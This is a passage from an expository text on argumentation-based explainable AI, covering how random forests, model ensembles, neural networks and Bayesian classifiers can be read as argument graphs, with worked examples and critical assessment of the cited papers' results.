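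For a 25-year-old patient with symptoms A and B, accepting the matching feature arguments rejects every rule that does not fit the patient and leaves one accepted rule per tree. Both rules support "positive" and attack "negative", so "positive" is accepted by two votes to none and "negative" is rejected.

Now suppose the patient has A but not B. The first tree still votes positive, but the other votes negative. Each class argument has one accepted supporter and one accepted attacker, so both classes stay undecided. The forest itself is tied and returns no label. The graph also shows why the trees disagree, since symptom A is enough for a positive vote from the first tree, while the other votes negative for a young patient without B. A doctor could use this to decide whether to check for symptom B again, since the trees would agree if it were present.

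The patient is not part of the graph. One graph covers the entire forest, and each labelling of it corresponds to one kind of patient. The three symptoms and two age ranges give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds, and the forest treats all patients of the same kind alike. Potyka and colleagues call a labelling bi-stable if it meets the two conditions and leaves nothing undecided, and they state two results about such labellings:

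- Correctness: a bi-stable labelling accepts a class exactly when the forest returns that class for the corresponding inputs.
- Completeness: every input for which the forest returns a label has a bi-stable labelling that represents it, and tied inputs have none.

Together these would make the graph's fidelity perfect, not only for the inputs that someone happened to test but for every possible input.

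But the top layer doesn't show the margin of the vote. In a forest of 101 trees, the graph accepts "positive" whether the vote is 51 to 50 or 101 to 0, and a reader has to count the accepted rules in the middle layer to find out which.

Counting votes also overstates how certain individual trees are. Suppose 6 of the 10 training patients in one tree's active leaf were positive, and 4 of the 10 in the other tree's. The probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, differ only mildly, but the trees cast opposite votes, so the entropy split described earlier would count all of the uncertainty as epistemic. Some software, including the widely used scikit-learn library, averages the leaf probabilities instead of counting votes. If three trees give "positive" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57, so such a forest returns "positive", although the graph would reject it by two votes to one.

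### Finding the ties

Potyka and colleagues call an input ambiguous if the trees' votes tie. The term describes the forest rather than the patient, so a tie can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. A truly ambiguous case may also produce no tie, if most trees happen to vote for the same class.

An odd number of trees rules out ties when there are two classes, but not when there are three or more. A developer might therefore want to know whether a forest has any ambiguous inputs. Potyka and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete, even if every feature is a yes-or-no question and no tree has more than four leaves. Running a proposed input through the forest is an easy way to check it, but no known method finds an ambiguous input in polynomial time for every forest that has one.

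The proof turns a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a forest. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each clause becomes a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For m clauses, the construction adds m single-leaf trees that always vote 0. The vote ties exactly when all m clause trees vote 1, which means every clause is true. A fast way to find ties would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Counting the ambiguous inputs is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of such a formula.

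These results are for the hardest possible forests, and an ordinary forest may be much easier to search. Building the graph is manageable, since it takes at most quadratic time in the size of the forest. The time is quadratic mainly because all the ranges of a feature attack each other. If a forest uses 200 thresholds for blood glucose, there are 201 ranges and 40,200 attacks between them. A computer can handle that many attacks, but no doctor will read them all, so people need summaries of the graph.

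### Three classes without a majority

The correctness and completeness results hold for two classes but fail for three. A forest returns the class with the most votes, whereas the semantics accepts a class only if it has more votes than all the others combined. With two classes these conditions are the same.

Suppose a forest has four trees, and two vote for class X, one for Y and one for Z, so the forest returns X. In the graph, the votes for Y and Z both attack X, so X has two accepted supporters and two accepted attackers and stays undecided. Y and Z each have one supporter and three attackers, so both are rejected. The labelling for this input is therefore not bi-stable even though the forest returned a label, which contradicts the completeness result.

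Correctness also fails when seven trees split their votes 3, 2 and 2. X has three supporters and four attackers, so it is rejected along with the other two classes. The labelling is bi-stable because nothing is undecided, but it accepts no class, even though the forest returns X.

| Votes for X, Y, Z | Forest | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | X | X accepted, Y and Z rejected |
| 2, 1, 1 | X | X undecided, Y and Z rejected |
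| 3, 2, 2 | X | All three rejected |
| 1, 1, 1 | Tie | All three rejected |

The last row shows the opposite error. The forest can't decide, but the graph has a bi-stable labelling, so a count of such labellings would include this input among the decided ones. The published proofs wrongly assume that a majority of the trees vote for the winning class.

The failure affects only the top layer. The graph still accepts the right rule in every tree, so a reader who counts the accepted rules for each class gets the correct votes. The failure is even informative for someone interested in uncertainty, since when a class wins with 3 votes out of 7, most of the trees voted for other classes. But "rejected" then means only that the class lacks a majority, and a user who thinks it means the forest chose another class will be wrong.

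### Shares of possible inputs

Potyka and colleagues summarise such a large graph by looking for sufficient and necessary reasons. A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for a class if every bi-stable labelling that accepts those values also accepts the class. In the medical example, having symptom B and being 35 or younger is sufficient for "positive", whatever the other symptoms. A set of feature values is a necessary reason for a class if every bi-stable labelling that accepts the class also accepts those values. The absence of A is necessary for "negative", because if A is present, the first tree votes positive and "negative" can at best tie.

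Few reasons hold without exception in a large forest, so the paper relaxes both definitions. Values are δ-sufficient for a class if a share δ of the labellings that accept the values also accept the class. They are δ-necessary if a share δ of the labellings that accept the class also accept the values. In the experiments, "almost sufficient" and "almost necessary" mean a share of at least 0.9. An almost sufficient reason must also make the class at least 1.1 times as probable as it is without the reason.

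The shares come from a Markov network, a model that builds a probability distribution by multiplying small functions called factors. The network has a variable for each feature, each tree and the class. Each tree has a factor that equals 1 if the rule assigned to the tree is the active one for the chosen features, and 0 otherwise. A last factor equals 1 if the assigned class has more votes than any other class, and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 for every combination that the forest could produce and 0 for everything else, including ties. Dividing by the number of combinations with a product of 1 makes them equally likely. The class factor selects the class with the most votes, as the forest does, so the problem with three classes does not affect the network's numbers.

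The first tree of the medical example is small enough to work through as a forest of its own, because it uses only A and B and so has four combinations. Three of them lead to "positive", so the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.75. That probability is 0.5 when B is absent and rises to 1 when B is present, which makes B a sufficient reason for "positive". Only the combination with neither symptom leads to "negative", so the absence of A and the absence of B are both necessary for "negative".

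These numbers are shares of possible inputs, not of patients. If each symptom occurred in 1% of patients, independently of the other, the tree would label only about 2% of patients positive, but the network's probability for "positive" would still be 0.75. The numbers also don't give the chance that a label is right. Swapping the two labels throughout the training data would make the forest wrong about nearly everyone, and the network would give the same shares with the class names exchanged.

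Because exact calculation is hard, the program estimates the shares by sampling. It picks a random range for every feature, runs the forest, and records a label or a tie. For each possible reason, it then counts how often inputs with matching feature values got the expected label. A further stage tests pairs of values, fixing both in advance so that no samples are wasted. Sampling 10,000 inputs took about 50 seconds on a laptop.

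| Dataset | Inputs without a tie | An almost sufficient reason | Share | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers, three species) | 98% | Petal length 5.0–5.14 cm, for *virginica* | 1.0 | 407 |
| Mushroom | 97.5% | Foul odour, for "poisonous" | 0.99 | 4,982 |
| PIMA (diabetes) | 98% | Glucose above 196.5, for "positive" | 0.95 | 228 |
| PIMA (diabetes) | 98% | Family-history score 1.180–1.181, for "positive" | 0.93 | 44 |

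Most of the table is plausible, but the last row reflects where the trees' thresholds happened to fall, not a medical finding. Its range is only one thousandth wide, yet the program gives it the same weight in sampling as any other range of that feature, because the sampling doesn't account for a range's width or how many patients fall into it.

Sampled inputs can be far from real ones, as the mushroom example shows. The forest labelled about 14% of the samples without a tie edible (1,380 of roughly 9,750), whereas about half of the mushrooms in the dataset are edible. The program also treats each odour as a separate yes-or-no feature and samples each one independently, so a sampled mushroom can have several odours at once or none. The 2.5% tie rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the forest would fail to classify a real mushroom.

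Sampling error adds to this. Potyka and colleagues' bound requires about 4,900 matching samples to guarantee an error below 5% with 95% confidence when the share is 0.9, but the estimate for each pair of values uses only about 100. A pair with a true share of 0.85 would reach the threshold of 0.9 by chance about one time in ten, and the program tests a great many pairs. The short runs are reasonable for a proof of concept, which is how the paper presents the experiments, but a user who wants to rely on a particular reason should rerun the program with more samples.

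For a single patient, then, the active rules and the votes behind them show how uncertain the diagnosis is. The network instead shows how the forest behaves across all possible inputs. That can expose a strange rule, like the family-history one, but it doesn't show how much a patient should trust the diagnosis.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

All the trees in a forest belong to one model. If a bank trains several separate models, they may be about equally accurate overall but disagree on a particular applicant. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unemployed 33-year-old with a low credit rating who applies for a loan. Two of the bank's three models reject the application and one accepts it.

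The usual way to resolve the disagreement is a majority vote, which rejects the applicant here. In an argument graph, each model attacks every model that gives a different label. Preferred semantics returns two sets, one with the two models that reject and one with the model that accepts. The grounded labelling leaves all three undecided, as it did with the arguments about Nixon. So far the graph adds no information to the two-to-one vote count.

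Jiang and colleagues add recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to get a different decision. Each model comes with a counterfactual explanation, a slightly altered version of the applicant that the model would give the other label. One altered version might have a higher credit rating, for instance, and another might have a job. A change that reverses one model's decision may not reverse another's, so an applicant could follow the advice and be rejected again.

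After the models vote, the bank can choose which recommendations to offer in two simple ways. It can offer those of all the models on the winning side, which Jiang and colleagues call augmented ensembling, but some of these will fail on other winning models. Or it can offer only those that work for every winning model, which they call robust ensembling, but there may be none.

### Which models and recommendations survive

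Argumentative ensembling decides on the label and the recommendations together. The procedure for one applicant is as follows.

1. Every model is an argument, and so is every recommendation.
2. Each model and its own recommendation support each other.
3. Two models attack each other if they give the applicant different labels.
4. A model and another model's recommendation attack each other if the recommendation would not change that model's label.
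5. If the user prefers some models to others, an attack from a less preferred model on a more preferred one disappears. Recommendations inherit the rank of the model they came from.
6. The semantics finds the largest sets of arguments that contain no conflict and defend themselves, which means that they attack whatever attacks them. The set with the most members wins, and its models determine the label.

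The preference can be based on anything the bank can measure, such as accuracy, simplicity or fairness. A low-ranked model can still be included, but only if a higher-ranked model with the same label defends it.

The graph can show a disagreement even where a vote is unanimous. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally ranked models all give an applicant the same label, but the recommendations of models 1 and 2 do not work for model 3. The surviving sets are models 1 and 2 with their recommendations, and model 3 with its own. If the label is a rejection, the models agree that the applicant should not get the loan now but disagree on what would have to change.

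The paper's main example uses five models to show how recommendations and preferences can overturn a vote. Models 1, 2 and 3 give the label 0, while models 4 and 5 give the label 1. Models 2 and 5 are the most accurate at 87%, followed by models 3 and 4 at 86% and model 1 at 85%. Simplicity breaks ties, so model 3 ranks above model 4, but models 2 and 5 are equally simple and share the top rank. Among the three models with label 0, model 2 rejects the other two models' recommendations, and model 1 rejects model 2's.

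Jiang and colleagues prove that when each recommendation works for the model it came from, the supports are not needed. Treating each model and its recommendation as one argument in a graph of Dung's kind gives the same result, and with five arguments the example is easy to follow:

- Model 2 can't stand together with model 1 or model 3, because of the failed recommendations. It can defend itself against model 5, which has the same rank, so it survives alone.
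- Models 1 and 3 accept each other's recommendations. But model 5 attacks both, and neither ranks high enough to attack it back, so they do not survive.
- Models 4 and 5 agree with each other. Model 5 counters the attacks of models 2 and 3, so both survive.

The set with models 4 and 5 is larger than the one with model 2, so the final label is 1, although three of the five models gave the label 0. Jiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the recommendations, but the ranking is just as necessary. If all five models ranked equally, models 1 and 3 could defend themselves and would tie with models 4 and 5 at two models each. The program resolves such ties in favor of the majority label, so the final label would be 0. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy therefore decides the applicant's case. Someone who sees the graph can discover this and ask whether so small a difference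 is a good enough reason.

The winning set doesn't show any disagreement between models, because the method selects a group of models that agree with each other. Jiang and colleagues mention that the program could report every surviving set instead of one, but leave this to future work. Reporting every set would be more useful for exposing uncertainty.

### Results against plain voting

Jiang and colleagues trained 150 small neural networks on each of three datasets, about loan approval (heloc), reoffending (compas) and credit risk (credit). The networks differed in size, random starting weights and the sample of data they learned from. The researchers then drew groups of 10, 20 or 30 networks, five times for each group size, and compared the methods on cases that none had seen in training. These are the averages for groups of 30, with no preferences between models.

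| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Models kept | Recommendations that work | Cases without any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | Vote, all recommendations | 71.8% | 94% | 62% | 0% |
| heloc | Vote, only shared ones | 71.8% | 94% | 100% | 41% |
| heloc | Argumentative | 71.6% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| compas | Vote, all recommendations | 85.9% | 98% | 53% | 0% |
| compas | Vote, only shared ones | 85.9% | 98% | 100% | 56% |
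| compas | Argumentative | 86.2% | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| credit | Vote, all recommendations | 71.0% | 81% | 73% | 0% |
| credit | Vote, only shared ones | 71.0% | 81% | 100% | 70% |
| credit | Argumentative | 68.3% | 55% | 100% | 0% |

The column "Recommendations that work" gives the average share of the kept models on which a recommendation works. Argumentative ensembling always finds at least one recommendation, and it reaches 100% on every dataset because no surviving set can contain both a model and a recommendation that fails on it. But this guarantee covers only the models in the winning set. On compas these are 31% of the bank's models, and the applicant's recommendation may fail on the rest.

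The "Models kept" column is the most informative about uncertainty. On compas, 98% of the models on average agree on the label, so a vote suggests hardly any doubt. Yet the largest group that also agrees on the recommendations contains only 31% of the models. Nearly all the models put the applicant on the same side of the boundary between the labels, but they place that boundary differently near the applicant. This is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, because the models differ in their training samples and random starts. However, the uncertainty is about what would happen if the applicant's situation changed, not about how likely the current label is to be correct. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether labels are wrong more often when fewer models are kept.

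The method loses little accuracy on two datasets but 2.7 percentage points on credit. It differed from the plain vote on 5.7% of the credit cases. With two classes, one of the two must be right whenever they differ, so the 2.7-point gap means the vote was right in about three out of four of these cases. On compas the method differed from the vote only 1% of the time, and was right in roughly two thirds of those cases. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2025 version and found the same 2.7-point gap on credit (68.2% for the method against 70.9% for the vote). Both papers describe accuracy as comparable or not compromised, which is too generous for that dataset.

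Preferring accurate models raised accuracy with 30 models to 72.9% on heloc, 86.5% on compas and 71.1% on credit, the best result on each dataset. However, Jiang and colleagues also prove that a model ranked strictly above all others belongs to every surviving set, because nothing can attack it. All the models in a set must agree on the label. If no two models have the same accuracy, as was the case in the experiments, the single most accurate model therefore always determines the final label, and the other 29 affect only the recommendations. The researchers also ranked the models by their accuracy on the same cases they used for scoring, so the figures are the accuracy of the best of 30 models, chosen in hindsight. A fair test would rank the models on one set of cases and score them on another.

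The later paper also compares four semantics and finds that they reduce to two. The stricter one, used for the results above, always keeps a model and its recommendation together. The looser one can in theory return recommendations without any model, though this never happened in the experiments. Solving the graph takes almost no time with up to 30 models. Building it requires testing every recommendation on every model, which for 30 models means 900 tests per applicant.

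### Classifiers that argue with rules

Argumentative ensembling treats each model as a black box that outputs a label and a recommendation. Sendi and colleagues (2019) had earlier used argumentation to compare classifiers' reasons. According to the survey by Rago and colleagues, Sendi's team trained neural networks and extracted rules from each one, either by approximating the network with a decision tree or by using a separate rule extraction method. Each rule lists some feature values, a class and the classifier's confidence score. Experts can add arguments of the same form.

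The classifiers exchange these rules in a dialogue. If two rules lead to different classes, an expert's argument takes priority. If there is no expert argument, the rule with the higher confidence score wins. Sendi and colleagues tested the method on recommending treatments for 40,000 simulated patients and on 11 standard two-class datasets. Without expert arguments, it was more accurate than ensembles of the original networks.

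As with Gómez and Chesñevar's clusters, a user can see which argument won and which it beat. Whether the better rule wins depends on calibration. A network that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time beats one that reports 80% and is right 80% of the time. Letting the highest score win also ignores how many classifiers are on each side. Methods that combine all the scores, for example with belief functions, take this into account.

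Two of Sendi's co-authors later developed the idea with Leila Amgoud in *Explainable Ensemble Classification Model based on Argumentation* (Abchiche-Mimouni, Amgoud and Zehraoui, 2023). Their method resolves conflicts between the rules once, before classifying any patient. Two rules attack each other if a single patient could satisfy both and they name different classes. A rule defeats one it attacks if it is at least as certain as that rule, and established medical knowledge has the maximum certainty of 1. The sceptical version of the method keeps only the rules that belong to every acceptable set. If none of them applies to a patient, the result is "undecided".

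This makes abstention a regular output, but the reason for it varies. Suppose one classifier has the rule "fever means flu" with a certainty of 0.8, and another has "a rash means measles" with 0.7. A patient could have both symptoms, so the rules conflict, and the flu rule permanently defeats the measles rule. A patient with a rash and no fever then gets "undecided", although one classifier had a rule for this case and no conflicting rule applied. If both rules had a certainty of 0.8, they would defeat each other, and even a patient with only a fever would get "undecided". Abchiche-Mimouni and colleagues prove that the remaining rules never contradict each other or the medical knowledge, but their short paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often the method abstains or whether the undecided cases are the difficult ones.

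## Reading neural networks and Bayesian classifiers as arguments for and against a class

The rules and votes in a random forest translate easily into arguments. A neural network consists of layers of neurons instead of rules and votes, and each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. This computation has nearly the same form as the one in a QBAF, so the network itself can serve as the argument graph. Bayesian classifiers work with explicit probabilities between named variables, so researchers instead derive the supports and attacks from how those probabilities change.

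### Neurons as arguments

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) shows that a QBAF with a suitable semantics reproduces a feed-forward network exactly. In such a network, values travel only from the inputs towards the outputs. Each neuron multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the products to a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total, z, to get the neuron's activation. Potyka uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

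The translation has four parts:

- Each neuron becomes an argument.
- A connection with a positive weight becomes a support and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. The edge keeps its weight.
- The logistic function turns the bias into a base score, so a bias of 0 gives a base score of 0.5.
- The activation is the argument's final strength.

An input neuron has no bias or incoming edges, so its base score is the value of its feature, scaled between 0 and 1.

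Suppose a network with two inputs, income and debts, and one output estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan. Income has a weight of 3, debts have a weight of −2, and the output has a bias of −0.5. The bias gives the claim "will repay" a base score of 0.38. For an applicant with an income of 0.8 and debts of 0.6, income supports the claim with 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and debts attack it with 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The total is −0.5 + 2.4 − 1.2 = 0.7, which the logistic function turns into a final strength of 0.67. Running the network in the ordinary way involves the same calculation and gives the same result.

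The sums are easier to interpret as odds. A base score of 0.38 means odds of about 0.61 to 1. Income multiplies these odds by e^2.4, or 11, and debts multiply them by e^−1.2, or 0.30. This gives odds of 2 to 1, which is again a strength of 0.67.

A second applicant has an income of 0.4 and no debts. Income adds 1.2 and nothing attacks the claim, so the total is again 0.7 and the strength is again 0.67. As with DF-QuAD, strong conflict and little evidence can produce the same strength. The edges distinguish the two applicants, because only the first has both a large support and a large attack.

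Potyka then checked the new semantics against 14 properties that argumentation researchers consider desirable. For example, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength should cancel out, and enough strong attackers should be able to push any claim close to 0. The semantics has all of them, except that a base score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. DF-QuAD does worse, even though it, unlike neural networks, was designed for argumentation. However, the proofs assume that every support has a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of −1. In a trained network, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out only if their weights are also the same size.

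The exact translation produces a graph as large and dense as the network, which Potyka acknowledges is a practical drawback. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and one output gives a graph with 3,050 edges. The hidden neurons, which lie between the inputs and the output, also have no names. "Neuron 17 supports neuron 62" correctly describes the computation, but a loan officer can't use it.

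### Merging similar neurons

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni address the size problem in *SpArX* (2023), whose title is short for "sparse argumentative explanations". Their method shrinks the network before translating it:

1. Run a set of examples through the network and record the activation of every hidden neuron.
2. Within each hidden layer, group neurons whose activations are similar across the examples.
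3. Replace each group with a single neuron, averaging the biases and weights of its members.
4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF, and leave edges with very small weights out of the drawing.

*SpArX* uses two measures of faithfulness, and lower is better for both. Input-output unfaithfulness compares the outputs of the small network with those of the original. Structural unfaithfulness compares the activation of each original hidden neuron with that of the merged neuron that replaced it. *SpArX* includes the second measure because an explanation can match a network's outputs without resembling how the network computes them. In their experiments, Ayoobi and colleagues found the method more faithful than existing ones. A follow-up, *ILLC* (2025), compresses the network one layer at a time to reduce structural unfaithfulness.

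Averaging partly cancels small influences that point in opposite directions. Suppose two hidden neurons respond almost entirely to income, but age also has a weight of +0.6 on the first and −0.4 on the second. The first supports the output with a weight of 3, and the second attacks it with a weight of 2. Being older therefore strengthens a supporter and weakens an attacker, both of which favour repayment. If most applicants in the examples are young, with an age value close to 0, the two neurons have nearly the same activations and the method merges them.

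The merged neuron gets an average weight of +0.1 from age. To keep the total effect on the output the same, its outgoing weight has to be the sum of the old ones, 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose that for some applicant, both neurons' activations and the output are 0.5 when age is 0. Raising age to 1 moves the output from 0.50 to 0.65 in the original network but only from 0.50 to 0.51 in the merged one, and the drawing would probably omit the edge from age. The error is largest for older applicants, for whom the network's epistemic uncertainty is likely to be high because few were in its training data.

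In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025) tested how much merging changes the apparent importance of arguments and edges. They scored each argument by how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the argument's base score. They then compared each group's score in the merged graph with the average score of its neurons in the original graph. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons.

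| Dataset | Rank correlation, 10% reduction | Rank correlation, 90% reduction | Top ten kept, 10% reduction | Top ten kept, 90% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.907 | 0.859 | 63% | 75% |
| Diabetes | 0.995 | 0.816 | 87% | 49% |
| Cancer | 0.965 | 0.824 | 86% | 47% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.994 | 0.926 | 93% | 53% |

The overall ranking of arguments stays largely the same, but on three of the four datasets about half of the ten most important arguments change when the network shrinks by 90%. On Iris, the top ten match better as the network shrinks, perhaps because the graphs become so small that most of the remaining arguments are in the top ten anyway. Edge scores, which Peacock and colleagues could test only on networks with at most ten neurons per layer, were preserved less well than argument scores.

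Even the good correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If the method merges two neurons with scores of +2 and −2, their average is 0, so a merged neuron with a score of 0 counts as perfectly preserved even though two strong, opposite influences have disappeared. However, the method never merges inputs, so a loss like the one in the age example can still show up in the score of age.

In a graph with several classes, the final strengths may not be class probabilities, even though each lies between 0 and 1. Peacock and colleagues show a small network for iris flowers in which the final strength is 0.99 for *versicolor* and 1.00 for *virginica*. A flower can't belong to both species, so their probabilities could not add up to more than 1. These strengths can because each output neuron applies the logistic function to its own total, whereas softmax would make the outputs sum to 1. A reader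 who saw only the 1.00 would not know that *versicolor* scored almost as high.

### Supports and attacks from changes in probability

It is hard to tell what a hidden neuron represents, but the variables of a Bayesian classifier usually have a meaning, such as a symptom or a market trend. Saying that one variable supports another is a factual claim about the classifier, and it can be wrong. In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) define three tests for whether the relations in an explanation match what the classifier does. Each test applies to one input at a time.

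- **Naive descriptive accuracy:** for every feature in the explanation, at least one other value would change the probability of the predicted class, with all the other features fixed.
- **Structural descriptive accuracy:** the explanation uses only links that exist in the classifier's own structure.
- **Dialectical descriptive accuracy:** if a variable is a supporter, every other value it could take would lower the probability of the result. If it is an attacker, every other value would raise it.

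Their own method, DARX (dialectically accurate relational explanations), changes the value at the start of each link in the classifier's structure. The link becomes a support if every change lowers the probability of the current value at the other end, and an attack if every change raises it. Otherwise, DARX draws no relation.

Their example is a small financial classifier. It first uses three features to predict whether consumer confidence will drop, then uses that prediction and the trend of a company's share price to predict a "problematic external event". When all four features are positive, the classifier predicts both a drop in confidence and an event, each with a probability of 0.60.

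| What changes | Result it affects | Probability before | Probability after | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative news cycle ends | Drop in confidence | 0.60 | 0.35 | Support |
| Housing market is no longer healthy | Drop in confidence | 0.60 | 1.00 | Attack |
| Currency is not devalued | Drop in confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| Confidence does not drop | External event | 0.60 | 0.00 | Support |
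| Share price trend reverses | External event | 0.60 | 1.00 | Attack |

The edges show the conflict behind both predictions, but not that the classifier loses some of its uncertainty between the two stages. The second stage treats the drop in confidence as a fact, although the first stage gave it a probability of only 0.60. The probability of an event is 0.6 if there is a drop and 0 if there isn't. Including the first stage's uncertainty therefore gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, which changes the prediction to "no event". An argument graph that copies the chain also copies this mistake, though a reader can find it if each node displays its probability.

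Albini and colleagues compared DARX with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each feature a positive or negative weight for its contribution to a prediction. In the financial example, SHAP gives the currency devaluation a small weight of 0.03 for the external event, although removing the devaluation would change nothing for this input. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and in some of those the devaluation matters. Albini and colleagues consider the weight misleading because a user will think the devaluation played a role in this case.

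They then measured the share of each method's reasons that fail the dialectical test, averaged over 100 inputs per dataset. With a simple classifier for the Shuttle dataset, the failure rate was 16% for SHAP and 17% for LIME. On HELOC, a loan dataset for which they used a chain of tree-based classifiers, the rates were 94% and 98%. Applying SHAP and LIME separately at each link of the chain reduced the rates to 78% and 82%.

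These figures show that the signs of SHAP and LIME weights poorly predict what would happen if one feature changed. But the test is strict, since a single alternative value with no effect causes a failure. DARX never fails because it draws only the edges that pass, so its perfect score does not show how many real influences it drops.

In a user study, 40 people who had passed attention checks looked at DARX graphs for the Shuttle classifier and predicted how the class probability would change when a reason was added. Most expected a supporter to raise the probability and an attacker to lower it. This result favours using support and attack edges, because people already read them that way. The study did not test whether the graphs helped people judge how reliable a prediction was.

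### Because or despite

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of its parents. It becomes a classifier when one of the variables is the class. In *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016) turn such a network into arguments for lawyers and judges, who are used to arguments but often struggle with probabilities.

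Their small example concerns whether a suspect committed a crime. A motive makes the crime more likely, and a psychologist's report is evidence of a motive. A DNA match is certain if the suspect is guilty or has an identical twin. Otherwise, its probability is one in a million. In the network, the probability that the suspect has a twin is 1%. The method has two phases.

1. Starting from the crime, build a support graph. A variable's supporters can be its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. Here they are the motive, the DNA match and the twin. The report in turn supports the motive.
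2. Once there is evidence, remove every branch that doesn't start from an observation. For each remaining variable, build one argument for each of its two outcomes from all of its supporters together. The stronger argument defeats the weaker one.

The method links the twin directly to the crime in the support graph, never through the DNA match. A match makes both guilt and a twin more likely, so a chain through the match would make a twin look like evidence of guilt, when a twin actually explains the match away.

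In most argumentation systems, the reasons for and against a claim form separate arguments that attack each other. Timmer and colleagues combine them in one argument, because a probability depends on all the evidence at once. The conclusion holds "because or despite" the premises. For example, an argument might conclude that the suspect was at the scene because the DNA matches, despite a witness who places him elsewhere. However, the argument does not mark which premises count against the conclusion. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) explains when it is appropriate to split a complex argument into simpler ones, which helps with this problem.

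An argument's strength can be measured by its likelihood ratio or its posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false, so it measures how far the evidence moves the odds. The posterior odds measure how probable the conclusion is given the evidence. The two can favour opposite conclusions. Suppose the psychologist reports a motive, the DNA matches and the suspect is known to have a twin. The match then proves nothing, but the report still makes guilt more likely than before, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.1. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the argument that the suspect committed the crime. But the probability of guilt is only about 13%, so the posterior odds favour the argument that he did not.

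If nobody knows whether the suspect has a twin, the same report and DNA match give a probability of guilt of about 94%. Nearly all of the remaining 6% comes from the possibility of a twin. But the second phase removes the twin from the graph because nobody has observed one. The judge receives the argument that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive and his DNA matches, which leaves out the one fact worth checking, whether he has a twin. The judge would receive the same argument if an investigator had ruled out a twin and the probability of guilt were above 99.99%.

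A larger case in the same paper shows how much the starting probabilities matter. A car crashed, the passenger blames the driver for speeding in a bend, and the driver blames the drunk passenger for pulling the handbrake. Both measures support the conclusion that the driver was not speeding, but the likelihood ratio is only 2.8, while the posterior odds are about 280,000 to 1. The difference comes from the network's probability table, which gives speeding in the bend a prior probability of one in 100,000. A judge who disputes that figure should put little trust in the odds, but she would not find the figure by following the qualitative argument.

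The weaker outcome always drops out of the grounded extension, so the method abstains only when both outcomes are equally strong. A tie means the probability is exactly one half if strength is measured by posterior odds, or that the evidence is irrelevant if it is measured by the likelihood ratio. Like a point prediction, the accepted conclusion doesn't show how close the two outcomes were. Timmer and colleagues stress that their arguments are meant to accompany the network's calculations and cannot replace them.

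### Edges that are right but leave things out

The methods so far share a rule called reinforcement, under which strengthening a supporter should raise the confidence in a claim and strengthening an attacker should lower it. DARX checks each edge against a version of this rule. Potyka, Yin and Toni point out in a short 2022 paper, *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, that a graph with no edges also obeys it. Reinforcement tests correctness, meaning that every influence in the graph exists in the classifier. An explanation also needs completeness, meaning that every influence in the classifier appears in the graph.

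They consider a graph that is meant to describe a classifier for all inputs. It has one argument per feature and one per class, and a feature supports a class only if raising the feature raises the probability of the class whatever the other features are. One of their examples is a drug that helps most patients but harms those with a particular condition. Suppose a classifier predicts recovery with these probabilities:

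| | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Drug | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The condition lowers the probability in both rows, so it attacks "recovery". The drug raises the probability in one column and lowers it in the other, so it gets no edge. The finished graph has a single attack, which is correct.

For a patient without the condition, taking the drug raises the predicted probability of recovery from 0.50 to 0.90, but the drug has no edge in the graph. The remaining attack also doesn't show how much the condition's effect depends on the drug. The same edge represents a decrease of 0.05 for a patient who doesn't take the drug and 0.80 for a patient who does.

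Potyka and colleagues' most extreme case is the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Each feature's effect always depends on the other feature, so the graph has no edges, even though the two features completely determine the output.

Drawing a new graph for each patient, as DARX does, solves the problem with the drug. For the patient above, removing the drug or adding the condition would lower the probability, so both facts become supporters. But graphs for single inputs miss another kind of interaction. Suppose a classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.9 if a patient has at least one of two warning signs, and 0.1 otherwise. If a patient has both signs, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.9. Neither sign gets an edge, so the graph is empty, even though the two signs together raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

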